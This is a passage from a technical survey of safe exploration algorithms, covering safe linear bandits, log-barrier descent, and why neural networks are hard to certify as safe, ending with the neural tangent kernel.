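Stronger smoothness assumptions also reduce the number of trials. To approximate a function of $d$ variables to within $\varepsilon$ from noise-free values, a learner needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ measurements if the function has $s$ bounded derivatives. A Lipschitz bound corresponds to $s = 1$. For six variables and an accuracy of 0.1, this is roughly a million measurements with $s = 1$ and a hundred with $s = 3$, ignoring constant factors. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) uses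 this kind of smoothness for systems with random disturbances. Its method starts from a known safe set of controls and expands it with kernel-based confidence bounds. The learning rates improve with the Sobolev regularity of the dynamics, which is roughly the number of derivatives whose squares have a finite integral. But a Sobolev space of high enough order is an RKHS, so a numerical band based on this assumption again requires a bound on a norm.

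## What do linear and convex constraints allow?

A learner that relies only on a Lipschitz constant finds out little about inputs far from its trials. If the engineer knows the form of $g$ and only a few numbers are missing, each trial also carries information about distant inputs. The simplest such form is linear. Put the origin at a known safe setting, and let $m > 0$ be the known margin by which that setting clears the threshold. A move to $x$ then leaves the margin

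$$g(x) - h = m - a^\top x,$$

where $a$ is an unknown vector of $d$ numbers. For a drone with two gains, the entries of $a$ are the metres of clearance lost per unit of each gain. In a safe linear bandit problem, the reward $\theta^\top x$ is also linear, with $\theta$ unknown. The learner sees noisy values of the reward and the constraint, but only at the action it takes.

If the inputs are scaled so that actions have length at most 1, and $a$ and $\theta$ each have length at most a known number $S$, then every action of length at most $m/S$ is safe, because it uses up at most the margin $m$. These actions supply the seed. In the linear example where safe learning was impossible, the safe radius $m/S$ was zero because the margin was zero.

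The theory also requires the action set to be star-convex around the safe setting, meaning it contains the whole line segment from that setting to any other action in the set. A controller satisfies this if the engineer can apply any fraction of an allowed change from the safe gains.

### One round of a safe linear bandit

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, choose a direction first and then decide how far to go. Their algorithm, ROFUL, begins each round with a least-squares estimate. If $z_s$ is the measured loss of margin at $x_s$, the estimate is

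$$\hat a_t = V_t^{-1}\sum_{s<t} z_s x_s, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^\top .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true $a$ lies in the following confidence ellipsoid in every round, and $\theta$ lies in a similar one:

$$(a-\hat a_t)^\top V_t\,(a-\hat a_t) \le \beta_t^2, \qquad \beta_t = R\sqrt{d\ln\frac{1+(t-1)/\lambda}{\delta/2}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S.$$

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions the learner has measured often and wide in the others. It gives the band $\hat a_t^\top x \pm \beta_t\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}$ for the loss of margin at $x$. With $\lambda = 1$, the square root equals the posterior standard deviation of a Gaussian process with a linear kernel.

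The algorithm next optimistically picks the action with the highest plausible reward among those that are safe for at least one vector in the ellipsoid. It then shrinks that action towards the origin until the action is safe for every vector in the ellipsoid or lies within the safe radius.

Suppose $S = 1$ and $m = 0.5$, so the safe radius is 0.5, and the first proposal $u$ has length 1. Its true cost is 0.4, so it is safe, but before collecting any data, the learner knows only that the cost is at most 1, so it halves $u$. The trial then uses 0.2 of the margin instead of 0.4, but the noise stays the same, so four such trials give as much information as one at full length.

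Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate is always exactly right, and the learner allows a margin of three standard errors. Nine trials at full length would certify $u$. The safe learner makes two trials at length 0.5, moves on to 0.61 and 0.69 as its band narrows, and certifies $u$ after 14 trials. With a safe radius of 0.1, the first trial would give only a hundredth as much information as a full-length one.

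### Why a small safe radius raises the regret

The argument behind a lemma by Sridharan and Yoo bounds the reward lost by shrinking. Suppose the learner multiplies the proposal $u$ by $c < 1$. Since $cu$ is the longest certified version of $u$, its highest plausible cost is exactly $m$. The proposal was possibly safe, so its lowest plausible cost was at most $m$, and the lowest plausible cost of $cu$ is at most $cm$. The band of plausible costs at $cu$ is therefore at least $(1-c)m$ wide. The reward lost is at most proportional to $1-c$, so it is at most proportional to the width of the band divided by $m$. As in the general regret bound, the total width of the bands over $T$ rounds grows only as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

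For ROFUL, Hutchinson and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every action is safe and

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T \le \frac{4S}{m}\,\beta_T\sqrt{2dT\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big)}.$$

(Their version is slightly tighter because it uses the true length of $\theta$ in place of one of the bounds.) For two gains, with $S = \lambda = 1$, $m = 0.5$, $R = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.70 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.09 per round over a million. The best possible reward is at most 1, so the bound is useful for a recommendation system with millions of users but not for a drone with 100 flights. Reducing the margin $m$ to 0.05 would make both figures ten times as large.

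### Better rates from learning while earning

Earlier algorithms lost more performance to safety because they explored in a separate phase. Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, studied convex losses that may change arbitrarily from round to round, where the algorithm sees the gradient of the loss after each action. Their algorithm spends the first $T_0$ rounds trying small random variations of a known safe action. It then computes a conservative safe set and keeps it for the rest of the run. It runs projected gradient descent within this set, stepping downhill and returning to the nearest point of the set whenever a step leaves it.

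The $T_0$ rounds of exploration add regret proportional to $T_0$. The edge of the conservative set lies inside the true boundary by a distance of order $1/\sqrt{T_0}$, which adds regret of order at most $T/\sqrt{T_0}$ over the run. The two terms balance at $T_0 = T^{2/3}$, or 10,000 rounds of exploration in a run of a million, and the total regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$ up to a logarithmic factor. Chaudhary and Kalathil simulated this case on a square safe set in two dimensions, and the regret followed the predicted rate.

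They left open whether regret of order $\sqrt T$ was possible without further assumptions. Previous safe linear bandit algorithms had achieved it by assuming a known minimum distance between the best action and the boundary, which makes little sense when the losses keep changing. Sridharan and Yoo achieved it for linear losses without such an assumption, using a shrinking step like ROFUL's. Over a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. The improvement comes from using the shrunken proposals both to measure the constraint and to earn reward.

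Pacchiano and colleagues reach the same rate with a learner that chooses only among certified actions. The learner multiplies its uncertainty about the reward by $1 + 2(1-r)/m$, where $r$ is the safe action's reward. With $r = 0.5$ and $m = 0.1$, the factor is 11. This draws the learner towards uncertain actions at the edge of the certified set. Without the factor, it might settle for a mediocre action because the best one was not yet certified.

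The factor is fixed and depends on worst-case quantities, whereas ROFUL's shrinking adapts to the data. In simulations with ten random directions, Hutchinson and colleagues found that ROFUL had lower average regret than one of the exaggerating algorithms when the margin was between 0.25 and 1. With margins between 0.05 and 0.25, average regret was similar, but ROFUL's results varied more.

| Work | What the learner sees | Regret, up to logarithmic factors |
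|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and Kalathil | Gradients of changing convex losses | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Linear reward of the chosen action | $\big(1 + \frac{1-r}{m}\big)\,d\sqrt T$ |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Linear reward of the chosen action | $d\sqrt T/m$ |
| Sridharan and Yoo | Changing linear losses of all actions | $d\sqrt T/m$ |

Neither the $\sqrt T$ nor the factor $d$ can be improved in general. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, in sufficiently long runs, every algorithm has regret of at least $d\sqrt T/(8e^2)$ on some linear problem. The bound also contains the $1/m^2$ term from their result for unrelated actions, and they leave open whether that dependence is optimal. But if the best direction is better than all others by a known gap, a variant of ROFUL identifies it in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of $\ln T$. The learner then only has to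 find the right length, and the $\sqrt T$ term no longer depends on $d$.

Finding the best certified action may be computationally intractable, even when the action set is convex. If the action set consists of finitely many lines that start at the safe action, Pacchiano and colleagues need to do only a simple search along each line, because the highest plausible reward on a line is always at one of its ends.

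All these results compare the learner with the best safe action, even if it lies exactly on the boundary. The Gaussian process algorithm of Amani and colleagues, which extends an earlier safe linear bandit algorithm to other kernels, has a weaker guarantee because the comparison includes only actions that clear the threshold by an extra $\varepsilon$. It samples the seed at random until it can certify the best of these actions. In the linear problem, the learner may never certify an action on the boundary, but it will certify a slightly shortened copy with almost the same reward. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, a 2024 paper on changing losses, lists Gaussian process constraints as future work.

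### Constraints that are not quite linear

The same shrinking step works if a known increasing function $\sigma$ distorts the constraint value, so that $g(x) - h = \sigma(m - a^\top x)$ with $\sigma(0) = 0$. This generalized linear constraint could describe a sensor that saturates. The distortion does not change which actions are safe, but where $\sigma$ is flat, different values of $a$ give almost the same reading. Sridharan and Yoo's bound on how much reward the learner loses per unit of band width grows by a factor of $r_\sigma/c_\sigma$. Here $c_\sigma$ is the smallest slope of $\sigma$ between −1 and 1, and $r_\sigma$ is the ratio of the largest slope to the smallest. The factor is about 5.7 for $\tanh$. The regret is still of order $\sqrt T$.

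A learner can also handle several linear limits at once. If it measures each of $k$ limits separately, Sridharan and Yoo's regret bound grows by a factor of $k$. In Hutchinson and colleagues' setting, an unknown matrix maps the action to several measured quantities that must together stay in a known convex set. For example, a robot's hand may have to stay inside a sphere. Regret is again of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors.

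Treating an approximately linear constraint as exactly linear is more dangerous. Suppose the true cost of going a fraction $s$ of the way along $u$ is $0.25s + 0.3s^2$, and the margin is again 0.5. An explore-then-commit learner that makes all its early trials at half length measures an average cost of 0.2. The linear model then predicts a cost of 0.4 at full length, so with enough data the learner certifies $u$ as safe. The true cost at full length is 0.55, which exceeds the margin, so the trial is unsafe.

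An engineer who knows that the cost stays within $\epsilon$ of some straight line through the origin can widen the band to allow for this deviation. A measured cost of 0.2 at half length implies a cost of at most $2(0.2 + \epsilon) + \epsilon = 0.4 + 3\epsilon$ at full length. Extrapolating from a safe radius of 0.1 would add $11\epsilon$ instead of $3\epsilon$. In this example, $\epsilon = 0.052$ is large enough to cover the deviation, and the learner certifies lengths up to 0.89, compared with a true limit of 0.94. Trials at other lengths would raise the certified limit only to about 0.90, so the learner would lose a little reward in every round and its regret would grow in proportion to $T$. The engineer also has to know $\epsilon$, and trials near the origin don't show how strongly the function curves further out.

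### Short steps without a global model

A learner can also avoid long extrapolations. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit no model of $g$ across the whole input space. Their algorithm, LB-SGD, needs only a current safe input, estimates of the values and slopes there, and a limit on how quickly the slopes can change. It replaces the constrained problem with the minimization of

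$$B_\eta(x) = -f(x) - \eta\ln\big(g(x)-h\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The second term is a log barrier, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches the boundary. With $m_t = g(x_t) - h$ as the current margin, a step of gradient descent on $B_\eta$ is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + s_t\Big(\nabla f(x_t) + \frac{\eta}{m_t}\nabla g(x_t)\Big),$$

with estimates in place of the true values and gradients. The first term moves the learner towards higher reward and the second pushes it away from danger. If $\eta = 0.01$, the weight on $\nabla g$ is about 0.03 at a margin of 0.3 and rises to 1 at a margin of 0.01. With several constraints, each adds a term of its own.

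The barrier alone doesn't make the algorithm safe, since a long step could jump straight over it. Safety depends on the step size $s_t$. Let $q_t$ be the rate at which $g$ changes in the direction of the step, and let $M$ be the smoothness constant of $g$, which limits how fast its gradient can change per unit of distance. Over a distance $\ell$, the margin can fall by at most $q_t\ell + M\ell^2/2$. The algorithm limits the distance to

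$$\ell_t = \frac{m_t}{2q_t + \sqrt{m_t M}},$$

which ensures that at least half the margin remains. (A second limit, needed for convergence, stops the gradient of the barrier from changing too much during a step.) With noisy data, the algorithm uses a lower limit on $m_t$ and an upper limit on $q_t$.

Suppose the drone has 0.3 m of clearance to spare, and clearance changes by 0.5 m per unit of gain in the direction of the step. With $M = 1$, the step can be 0.19 units long. If only a Lipschitz constant of 2 m per unit were known, a step that also kept half the margin could be just 0.075 units long. Usmanova and colleagues add that a Lipschitz constant is often harder to estimate than $M$, because it can depend on the size of the region. The slope of $x^2$, for instance, grows with distance from zero, although it changes at a constant rate.

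Methods based on quadratic local approximations use the same limit in all directions at once. If the learner knows the value and gradient at $x_t$, then

$$g(x) \ge g(x_t) + \nabla g(x_t)^\top(x-x_t) - \frac M2\|x-x_t\|^2.$$

The inputs at which the right-hand side is at least $h$ form a ball, and the learner can search anywhere inside it for the best next input. In the drone example, the ball extends 0.42 units in the direction of decreasing clearance and 1.42 units in the opposite direction. But an input at the edge might leave no margin, and the small variations needed to estimate the next gradient could then be unsafe. A practical method therefore has to keep some of the margin, and LB-SGD keeps half.

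### What log-barrier descent assumes and what it costs

The safety proof for LB-SGD requires a starting input with a positive margin, sub-Gaussian noise and known smoothness constants. For convergence, Usmanova and colleagues also assume that the safe region is bounded and that from every point near its boundary, some direction leads away from all the nearby limits at once. The smoothness constant is important prior knowledge, although they describe the method as requiring none about the structure of the constraints. Safe trials can't confirm this constant, just as they can't confirm a Lipschitz constant or a norm.

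Under these assumptions, every measurement is safe with the chosen probability, including those the learner makes only to estimate gradients. The table shows how the number of measurements grows with the target accuracy $\varepsilon$, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Problem | With noisy gradients | With noisy values only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | $1/\varepsilon^7$ | $d^2/\varepsilon^7$ | An approximate stationary point |
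| Convex | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | $d^2/\varepsilon^6$ | Reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe input |
| Strongly convex | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | $d^2/\varepsilon^5$ | Reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe input |

Here "convex" means that the reward has no separate peaks and the safe region has no dents, and "strongly convex" means that the reward also curves downwards at a guaranteed minimum rate. The high powers come mostly from noise. In the non-convex case the algorithm takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ steps. Because it divides by the margin, which may be small, it needs margin estimates accurate to about $\varepsilon^2$, and these take about $1/\varepsilon^4$ measurements per step. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the total number of measurements by 128. For convex problems with constraints known in advance, the best practical method that Usmanova and colleagues cite needs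 about $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ measurements, so they estimate that safety multiplies the number of measurements by a further $1/\varepsilon^3$. They knew of no lower bound that would show whether this increase is necessary.

LB-SGD scales much better with dimension than SafeOpt. Ten times as many parameters require 100 times as many measurements, whereas SafeOpt's requirement can grow exponentially. However, SafeOpt's bound grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$, which favours SafeOpt when there are few parameters and each trial is expensive. LB-SGD also needs no grid and no large matrix inversion, so it can process far more data.

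Usmanova and colleagues report that in their experiments, LB-SGD solved high-dimensional problems on which LineBO struggled. LineBO is a form of Bayesian optimization that searches along one line at a time, and it has a safety proof but no convergence rate for constrained problems. They also applied LB-SGD to a large reinforcement learning task, where they describe the aim as minimizing violations, which is weaker than what the theorem guarantees. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers*, a 2025 survey, reports that LB-SGD did better than earlier safe Bayesian optimization on high-dimensional tasks.

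### A local optimum or the best reachable input

In the non-convex case, LB-SGD stops where the gradients of the reward and the barrier nearly cancel, so that $\nabla f(x_t) + \lambda\nabla g(x_t)$ is close to zero with $\lambda m_t = \eta$. Such an input is an approximate Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, where no small safe move noticeably improves the reward to first order. It is usually a local optimum, although the theorem doesn't exclude a saddle point.

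SafeOpt searches for the best input that safe trials can reach. Suppose the reward has a peak of 0.6 near the seed and another of 1.0 further away, with a safe dip between them. LB-SGD climbs the nearer peak and stays there, however many measurements it makes. SafeOpt also tests low-reward expanders, so it finds the higher peak if its assumptions hold and the margin along the way is large enough. An engineer could restart LB-SGD from other safe inputs, but the algorithm only certifies inputs close to its own path, so the engineer would need another way to find a safe starting point near the second peak.

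## Why are general neural networks hard to certify?

Linear constraints support long extrapolations only if the true constraint is close to linear, and log-barrier descent certifies only inputs near its path. A neural network can fit almost any shape and often predicts well at inputs absent from its training data, but its predictions are hard to certify. It computes its output in layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. Most of the theory uses the ReLU activation, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0,z)$. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network fits the data.

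A safety certificate has to hold at one particular untried input, and a network that predicts well on average can still have a large error there. *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) gives an example using a wavy function of one variable. A network trained on 1,000 samples drawn uniformly from the input range had an average error of 0.0028 but a worst error of 0.19, almost 70 times as large.

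The average error limits how common large errors can be. If it is 0.0028, at most 2.8% of inputs can have an error above 0.1, so an engineer who picked settings at random would rarely hit one. But a safe learner favours settings where the network overestimates the clearance, so the 2.8% limit doesn't apply to its choices. The average also applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. A safe learner collects its data inside the certified set, and a small average error there doesn't limit the error just outside it.

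### A spike between the samples

Berner and colleagues proved that this gap can be enormous. Consider all ReLU networks with $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, $L \ge 3$ layers of width up to $3d$, and no weight or constant larger than $c$. Suppose an algorithm can recover every one of these networks to within $\varepsilon$ at every input from $m$ samples. Then

$$m \ge \left(\frac{c^L(3d)^{L-1}}{1536\,d\,\varepsilon}\right)^{d}.$$

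The reason is that a small network can produce a narrow spike anywhere. With one input, the function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y+w) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)\big)$$

is a triangle of height $w/2$ centred at $y$, and it is zero at every input more than $w$ away. With $d$ inputs, the network adds up one such triangle per input and subtracts a constant, so that the total is positive only if every input is within $w$ of the centre. Each later layer can then multiply the height by up to $3dc$.

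Dividing the range of each of the $d$ inputs into $k$ parts gives $k^d$ boxes, each with room for a spike. If the learner takes fewer than $k^d$ samples, at least one box has no sample. A function that is zero except for a spike in that box produces the same readings as a function that is zero everywhere, so the learner must give the same answer for both. For one of them, the answer is wrong by at least half the height of the spike. With 15 inputs and $k = 10$, there are $10^{15}$ boxes.

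Choosing the samples cleverly doesn't help. As long as every reading is zero, an adaptive learner tries the same inputs it would have tried if the function were zero everywhere, so the spike can sit in a box that those inputs miss. A learner that chooses at random still misses at least half the boxes if there are twice as many boxes as samples. The theorem covers both kinds of learner. It assumes noise-free readings and lets the learner sample anywhere, which a safe learner can't do.

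### More samples than atoms

Berner and colleagues' own example has 15 inputs, seven layers, weights up to 2 and a target accuracy of $1/1024$. The bound becomes

$$m \ge 2^{15}\cdot 2^{105}\cdot 45^{75} \approx 10^{160},$$

while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms.

Much of this number comes from the steepness of the functions in the class. With weights of 2 and a width of 45, the output of a seven-layer network can change by $2^7\cdot 45^6$, or about a trillion, per unit of a single input. If clearance is in metres and the inputs are controller gains, no engineer would consider such a function plausible. Another version of the theorem limits the sum of the squared weights and the sum of the squared constants in each layer. If each sum is at most 4, this version requires about $7\times10^{15}$ samples for the same accuracy. For an accuracy of 0.1, the formula gives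 less than one sample, which is not a useful bound. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that under strong limits on the weights, the exponential growth appears only at very fine accuracies.

They also proved an upper bound. For width $B$ and individual weights up to $c$, an algorithm exists that needs at most

$$m \le \left(\frac{d\,c^L B^{L-1}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

samples. In the example this is about $10^{243}$, so the two bounds are far apart, and Berner and colleagues suspect that neither is the best possible. But both grow as $\varepsilon^{-d}$, which means that halving the error multiplies the number of samples by $2^{15}$, or 32,768.

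The algorithm behind the upper bound uses nothing about the network except a Lipschitz constant derived from the limits on the weights, and it predicts a constant value around each sample. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, knowing that the function is a ReLU network therefore gives no better dependence on $\varepsilon$ than knowing its Lipschitz constant. For a learner with a general network class, the number of trials grows as rapidly as it does for CoLSafe or LoSBO, usually with a much larger constant.

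The $L^p$ error covers the range between average and worst-case error. It raises each error to the power $p$, averages, and takes the $p$-th root, so a larger $p$ gives more weight to large errors. Berner and colleagues' lower bound on this error shrinks as $m^{-1/p-1/d}$ for $m$ samples and $d$ inputs. With 15 inputs, ten times as many samples reduce the bound by a factor of 3.7 for $p = 2$, but only by a factor of 1.17 for the worst-case error. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) sharpened earlier limits of this kind and extended them to networks that map whole functions to functions. For these networks, the exponent of the best possible rate is at most of order $1/p$, so it falls to zero as $p$ grows and the error approaches the worst case.

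### Why kernels do better

Berner and colleagues note that the problem is specific to network classes. In one variable, $m$ samples determine a polynomial of degree less than $m$. In suitable reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces with a bounded kernel, point samples are enough for good approximation rates at every input.

If a function has RKHS norm at most $B$ and is zero at every tried input, its value at $x$ is at most $B\sigma_t(x)$, where $\sigma_t$ is the posterior standard deviation computed without noise. This is the height of the tallest spike the readings could have missed. For the squared exponential kernel, it is $0.17B$ midway between two readings one length scale apart, and $0.044B$ if they are half a length scale apart. Halving the gap therefore cuts the possible spike to about a quarter, whereas under a Lipschitz bound the spike would only halve. Further readings on either side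 increase this advantage, because a function in this kernel's RKHS can't be zero throughout a box unless it is zero everywhere.

Much of the practical advantage of Gaussian processes in safe exploration comes from the norm bound $B$, which excludes most spikes before the first trial, and the formula for $\sigma_t$, which gives the height of the rest. But this advantage depends on knowing $B$, and the information gain can still grow faster in higher dimensions.

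### The eluder dimension of a single unit

The eluder dimension, which limits how often a learner that has fitted all its data can still be surprised, is already exponential for a single ReLU unit. Li and colleagues consider the functions

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta^\top x + b), \qquad \|\theta\|^2 + b^2 \le R^2,$$

for inputs of length at most 1. They prove that for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $R/4$,

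$$\dim_E(\varepsilon) \ge \left(\frac{R}{4\varepsilon}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For $R = 2$, take many unit vectors such that $u^\top v \le 1-\varepsilon$ for every distinct pair $u, v$. For any one of these vectors $u$, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top x - (1-\varepsilon))$ equals $\varepsilon$ at $x = u$ and zero at all the others. A learner that has tried all the others and observed zero each time still cannot rule out the value $\varepsilon$ at $u$. The number of such vectors that fit on the sphere grows exponentially with $d$.

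With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 50 for two inputs, 125,000 for six and about $5.5\times10^{12}$ for 15. With 15 inputs and $Q_T = 5$, Sridharan and Yoo's limit on the number of trials with a band wider than $\varepsilon$ is more than $10^{18}$, which is too large to be a useful convergence guarantee.

The flat part of the ReLU causes the problem. If the activation is strictly increasing, with a slope always between $\mu > 0$ and 1, the eluder dimension of a single unit is at most of order $(d/\mu^2)\ln(R/\varepsilon)$. A "leaky" ReLU with slope $a = 0.01$ below zero satisfies this condition, although $1/\mu^2$ is then 10,000. The improvement disappears as soon as the network can combine units, because

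$$\mathrm{leaky}(z) + a\,\mathrm{leaky}(-z) = (1-a^2)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently found exponential growth. Their theorem gives a lower bound of order $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}$ for one-layer networks. The exponent is higher than Li and colleagues', but the theorem doesn't state the limit on the weights.

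A large eluder dimension only weakens an upper bound on regret, so it doesn't prove that learning is slow. Dong and colleagues give a lower bound, showing that with noiseless rewards of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x + b)$, finding the best action to accuracy $\varepsilon$ can take on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(d-2)}$ trials. The reward is positive only in a small region and zero elsewhere, and readings of zero barely narrow down where that region is. This difficulty would remain even if every action were safe.

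They also show that an optimistic learner, which always tries the action with the highest plausible reward, needs exponentially many trials if it allows for any two-layer network of width $d$, even when the true reward is linear. It keeps testing places where the reward might spike, and each test rules out only a tiny part of the network class. SafeOpt chooses its maximizers by similar optimism, so giving it a general network class could waste trials even on an easy reward function.

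Dong and colleagues' algorithm, ViOlin, avoids optimism. It fits a model that predicts the reward and its slopes and curvatures, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, its average reward approaches that of a local maximum at a rate that depends only logarithmically on the number of inputs. Neither ViOlin nor LB-SGD guarantees finding the global optimum, and ViOlin also lacks LB-SGD's safety guarantee, because the action it takes may be far from any tried input. The analysis also assumes noise-free rewards, since ViOlin estimates slopes and curvatures from tiny differences between readings.

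### What the bounds mean for a safe learner

Under realizability, a network-based safety certificate remains correct despite these results, because the band is valid however wide it is. But a very wide band certifies almost no settings. Suppose the clearance is 0.8 m at every setting and the threshold is 0.5 m. The class in the 15-input example contains both this constant function and the same function with a narrow dip below the threshold. Even with noise-free readings, the learner could not certify any setting more than a billionth of a unit from every tested one, unless it was in the seed.

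However, safe exploration needs only a lower limit on $g$ along some path from the seed to a good setting, rather than accuracy at every input. The learner can ignore dips in regions it never enters. This reduces the number of trials, but the learner must still rule out a dip at each new setting on the path. In the constant-clearance example, it can't take even one useful step.

General neural networks are also hard to certify computationally. As with any complicated class, a program that searches for the lower limit may stop at a local minimum and issue a false certificate. Finding the exact minimum may not be feasible, since Blum and Rivest showed in 1992 that even training a three-unit network can be NP-complete, so no known method solves all cases in reasonable time. With a Gaussian process, a formula gives the minimum.

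The bounds also describe only the worst case. Every algorithm fails on some network in the class, but that network may look nothing like the clearance of a drone. Berner and colleagues leave open whether such failures are typical. They tested ordinary training on target networks with random weights, in 8,640 runs with one or three inputs and up to 100,000 samples. The worst error was clearly larger than the average error, and with one input it seemed to stop improving. For the hardest target with one input and 100 samples, the best trained network had a worst error of 0.0027, about seven times its root-mean-square error of 0.00039, because the target had spikes between the samples. Random targets therefore show the same kind of error as the proof, but the errors are much smaller than the theorem allows.

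*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that gradient descent tends to find networks without hidden spikes. It constructs many different functions from ReLU units that can agree on all $n$ random samples, and uses them to derive a lower bound on the gap between training error and the error on new data. Stable minima are solutions at which gradient descent can settle, so considering only those solutions is not enough to rule out spikes.

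Knowing more about the target $g$ can help. If an engineer knows that a low-degree polynomial approximates $g$ well, a program can fit the polynomial and then write it as a network. Berner and colleagues note that this is very different from ordinary deep learning, because the polynomial fixes most of the weights in advance. An engineer who knows that clearance changes by at most 2 m per unit can likewise discard all steeper networks. The Lipschitz certificate then keeps the drone safe, so a trained network could replace LoSBO's Gaussian process as a guide to the search.

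### Smooth activations

The newest results concern networks without kinks. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing that ReLU networks, which have kinks, can converge slowly even when the target is smooth. It considers sufficiently wide and deep networks with a bounded slope that minimize the squared error on $n$ random samples. For some smooth target with $d$ inputs, the worst error shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, up to constants, even if the average error shrinks at the best possible rate. With 15 inputs, halving the worst error can therefore take 65,536 times as much data. This complements Berner and colleagues' theorem, where the targets themselves have spikes.

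Smoothness matters because a large error in a small region requires large derivatives. If the error has bounded derivatives up to order $\alpha$ and a root-mean-square size of $e$, the worst error over $d$ inputs is at most of order $e^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. With 15 inputs and $e = 0.001$, ignoring constants, the worst error could be 0.44 for $\alpha = 1$ but only 0.01 for $\alpha = 15$. For a ReLU network, $\alpha$ can't exceed 1 because the network's slope jumps at each kink. Activations such as SiLU and GELU, which are common in current language models, have derivatives of every order.

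For networks with these activations, Ding and colleagues prove a rate that doesn't depend directly on $d$. The target must be a composition of simpler functions. If each of these has $t$ inputs and about $\beta$ bounded derivatives, let $\gamma^*$ be the smallest value of $\beta/t$. With light-tailed noise, the expected worst error shrinks roughly as

$$n^{-0.99\,\gamma^*/(2\gamma^*+2)}.$$

If every component has two inputs and four bounded derivatives, then $\gamma^* = 2$, and halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

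Their simulations show an improvement, but the accuracy is still too low for a certificate. They trained very small networks on a function of eight inputs with heavy-tailed noise. The table gives one representative setting with 2,048 samples.

| Network | Root-mean-square error | Worst error on 10,000 test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 1.51 |
| SiLU | 0.26 | 1.18 |
| SiLU with residual connections | 0.22 | 1.01 |

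Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which makes training easier. The best network's worst error was still almost five times its root-mean-square error and about a quarter of the function's range. The worst error over all inputs could be larger than the worst among 10,000. With 512 or 1,024 samples, the plain SiLU network had a larger root-mean-square error than the ReLU network but a smaller worst error.

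The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the network that best approximates the target has derivatives of every order within a specified limit, and the learner searches only among networks that respect this limit. The theorem assumes the limit holds over the whole input space, but Ding and colleagues prove such a limit for approximating networks only outside an arbitrarily small part of it, and a narrow dip could lie in that part.

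Even if the assumption holds, a safe learner can't use the theorem directly. The theorem gives a rate with unspecified constants, so there is no numerical lower limit to compare with the threshold. It also requires independent samples from the whole input space, but a safe learner can't sample the unsafe region.

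## Which restricted neural networks come with proofs?

A general neural network can represent a narrow dip between any two tested settings, so researchers have proved more about restricted networks. Some make the network so wide that training barely changes its weights. Others freeze, before the first trial, every layer except the last. A third approach does not restrict the network but limits how far the trials may differ from the training data.

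### How a very wide network becomes kernel regression

Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, and multiply the sum of their outputs by $1/\sqrt m$. To change the output by one unit, training needs to move each weight by only about $1/\sqrt m$, because $m$ contributions of size $(1/\sqrt m)(1/\sqrt m)$ add up to one. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01, while its random starting value is typically around 1. Over such short distances the output is almost a linear function of the weights:

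$$N(x;W) \approx N(x;W_0) + \psi(x)^\top (W-W_0).$$

Here $W_0$ contains the starting weights, and $\psi(x)$ lists how fast the output at $x$ changes with each weight at the start of training. The trained network is therefore close to a linear model whose features $\psi(x)$ were fixed before any data arrived.

Suppose the initial output is zero everywhere, and training minimizes the squared errors plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the starting weights. The solution is then the Gaussian process formula for the posterior mean $\mu_t$, with the kernel $\psi(x)^\top\psi(x')$. As $m$ grows, this kernel approaches a fixed function that no longer depends on the random starting weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For a two-layer ReLU network and inputs of length 1, it is

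$$k(x,x') = \frac{2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta + \sin\theta}{\pi},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. The kernel equals 2 for identical inputs, 0.94 at 60 degrees, 0.32 at a right angle and 0 for opposite inputs. (To use it for controller gains, an engineer can append a constant to the list of gains and rescale the list to length 1.)

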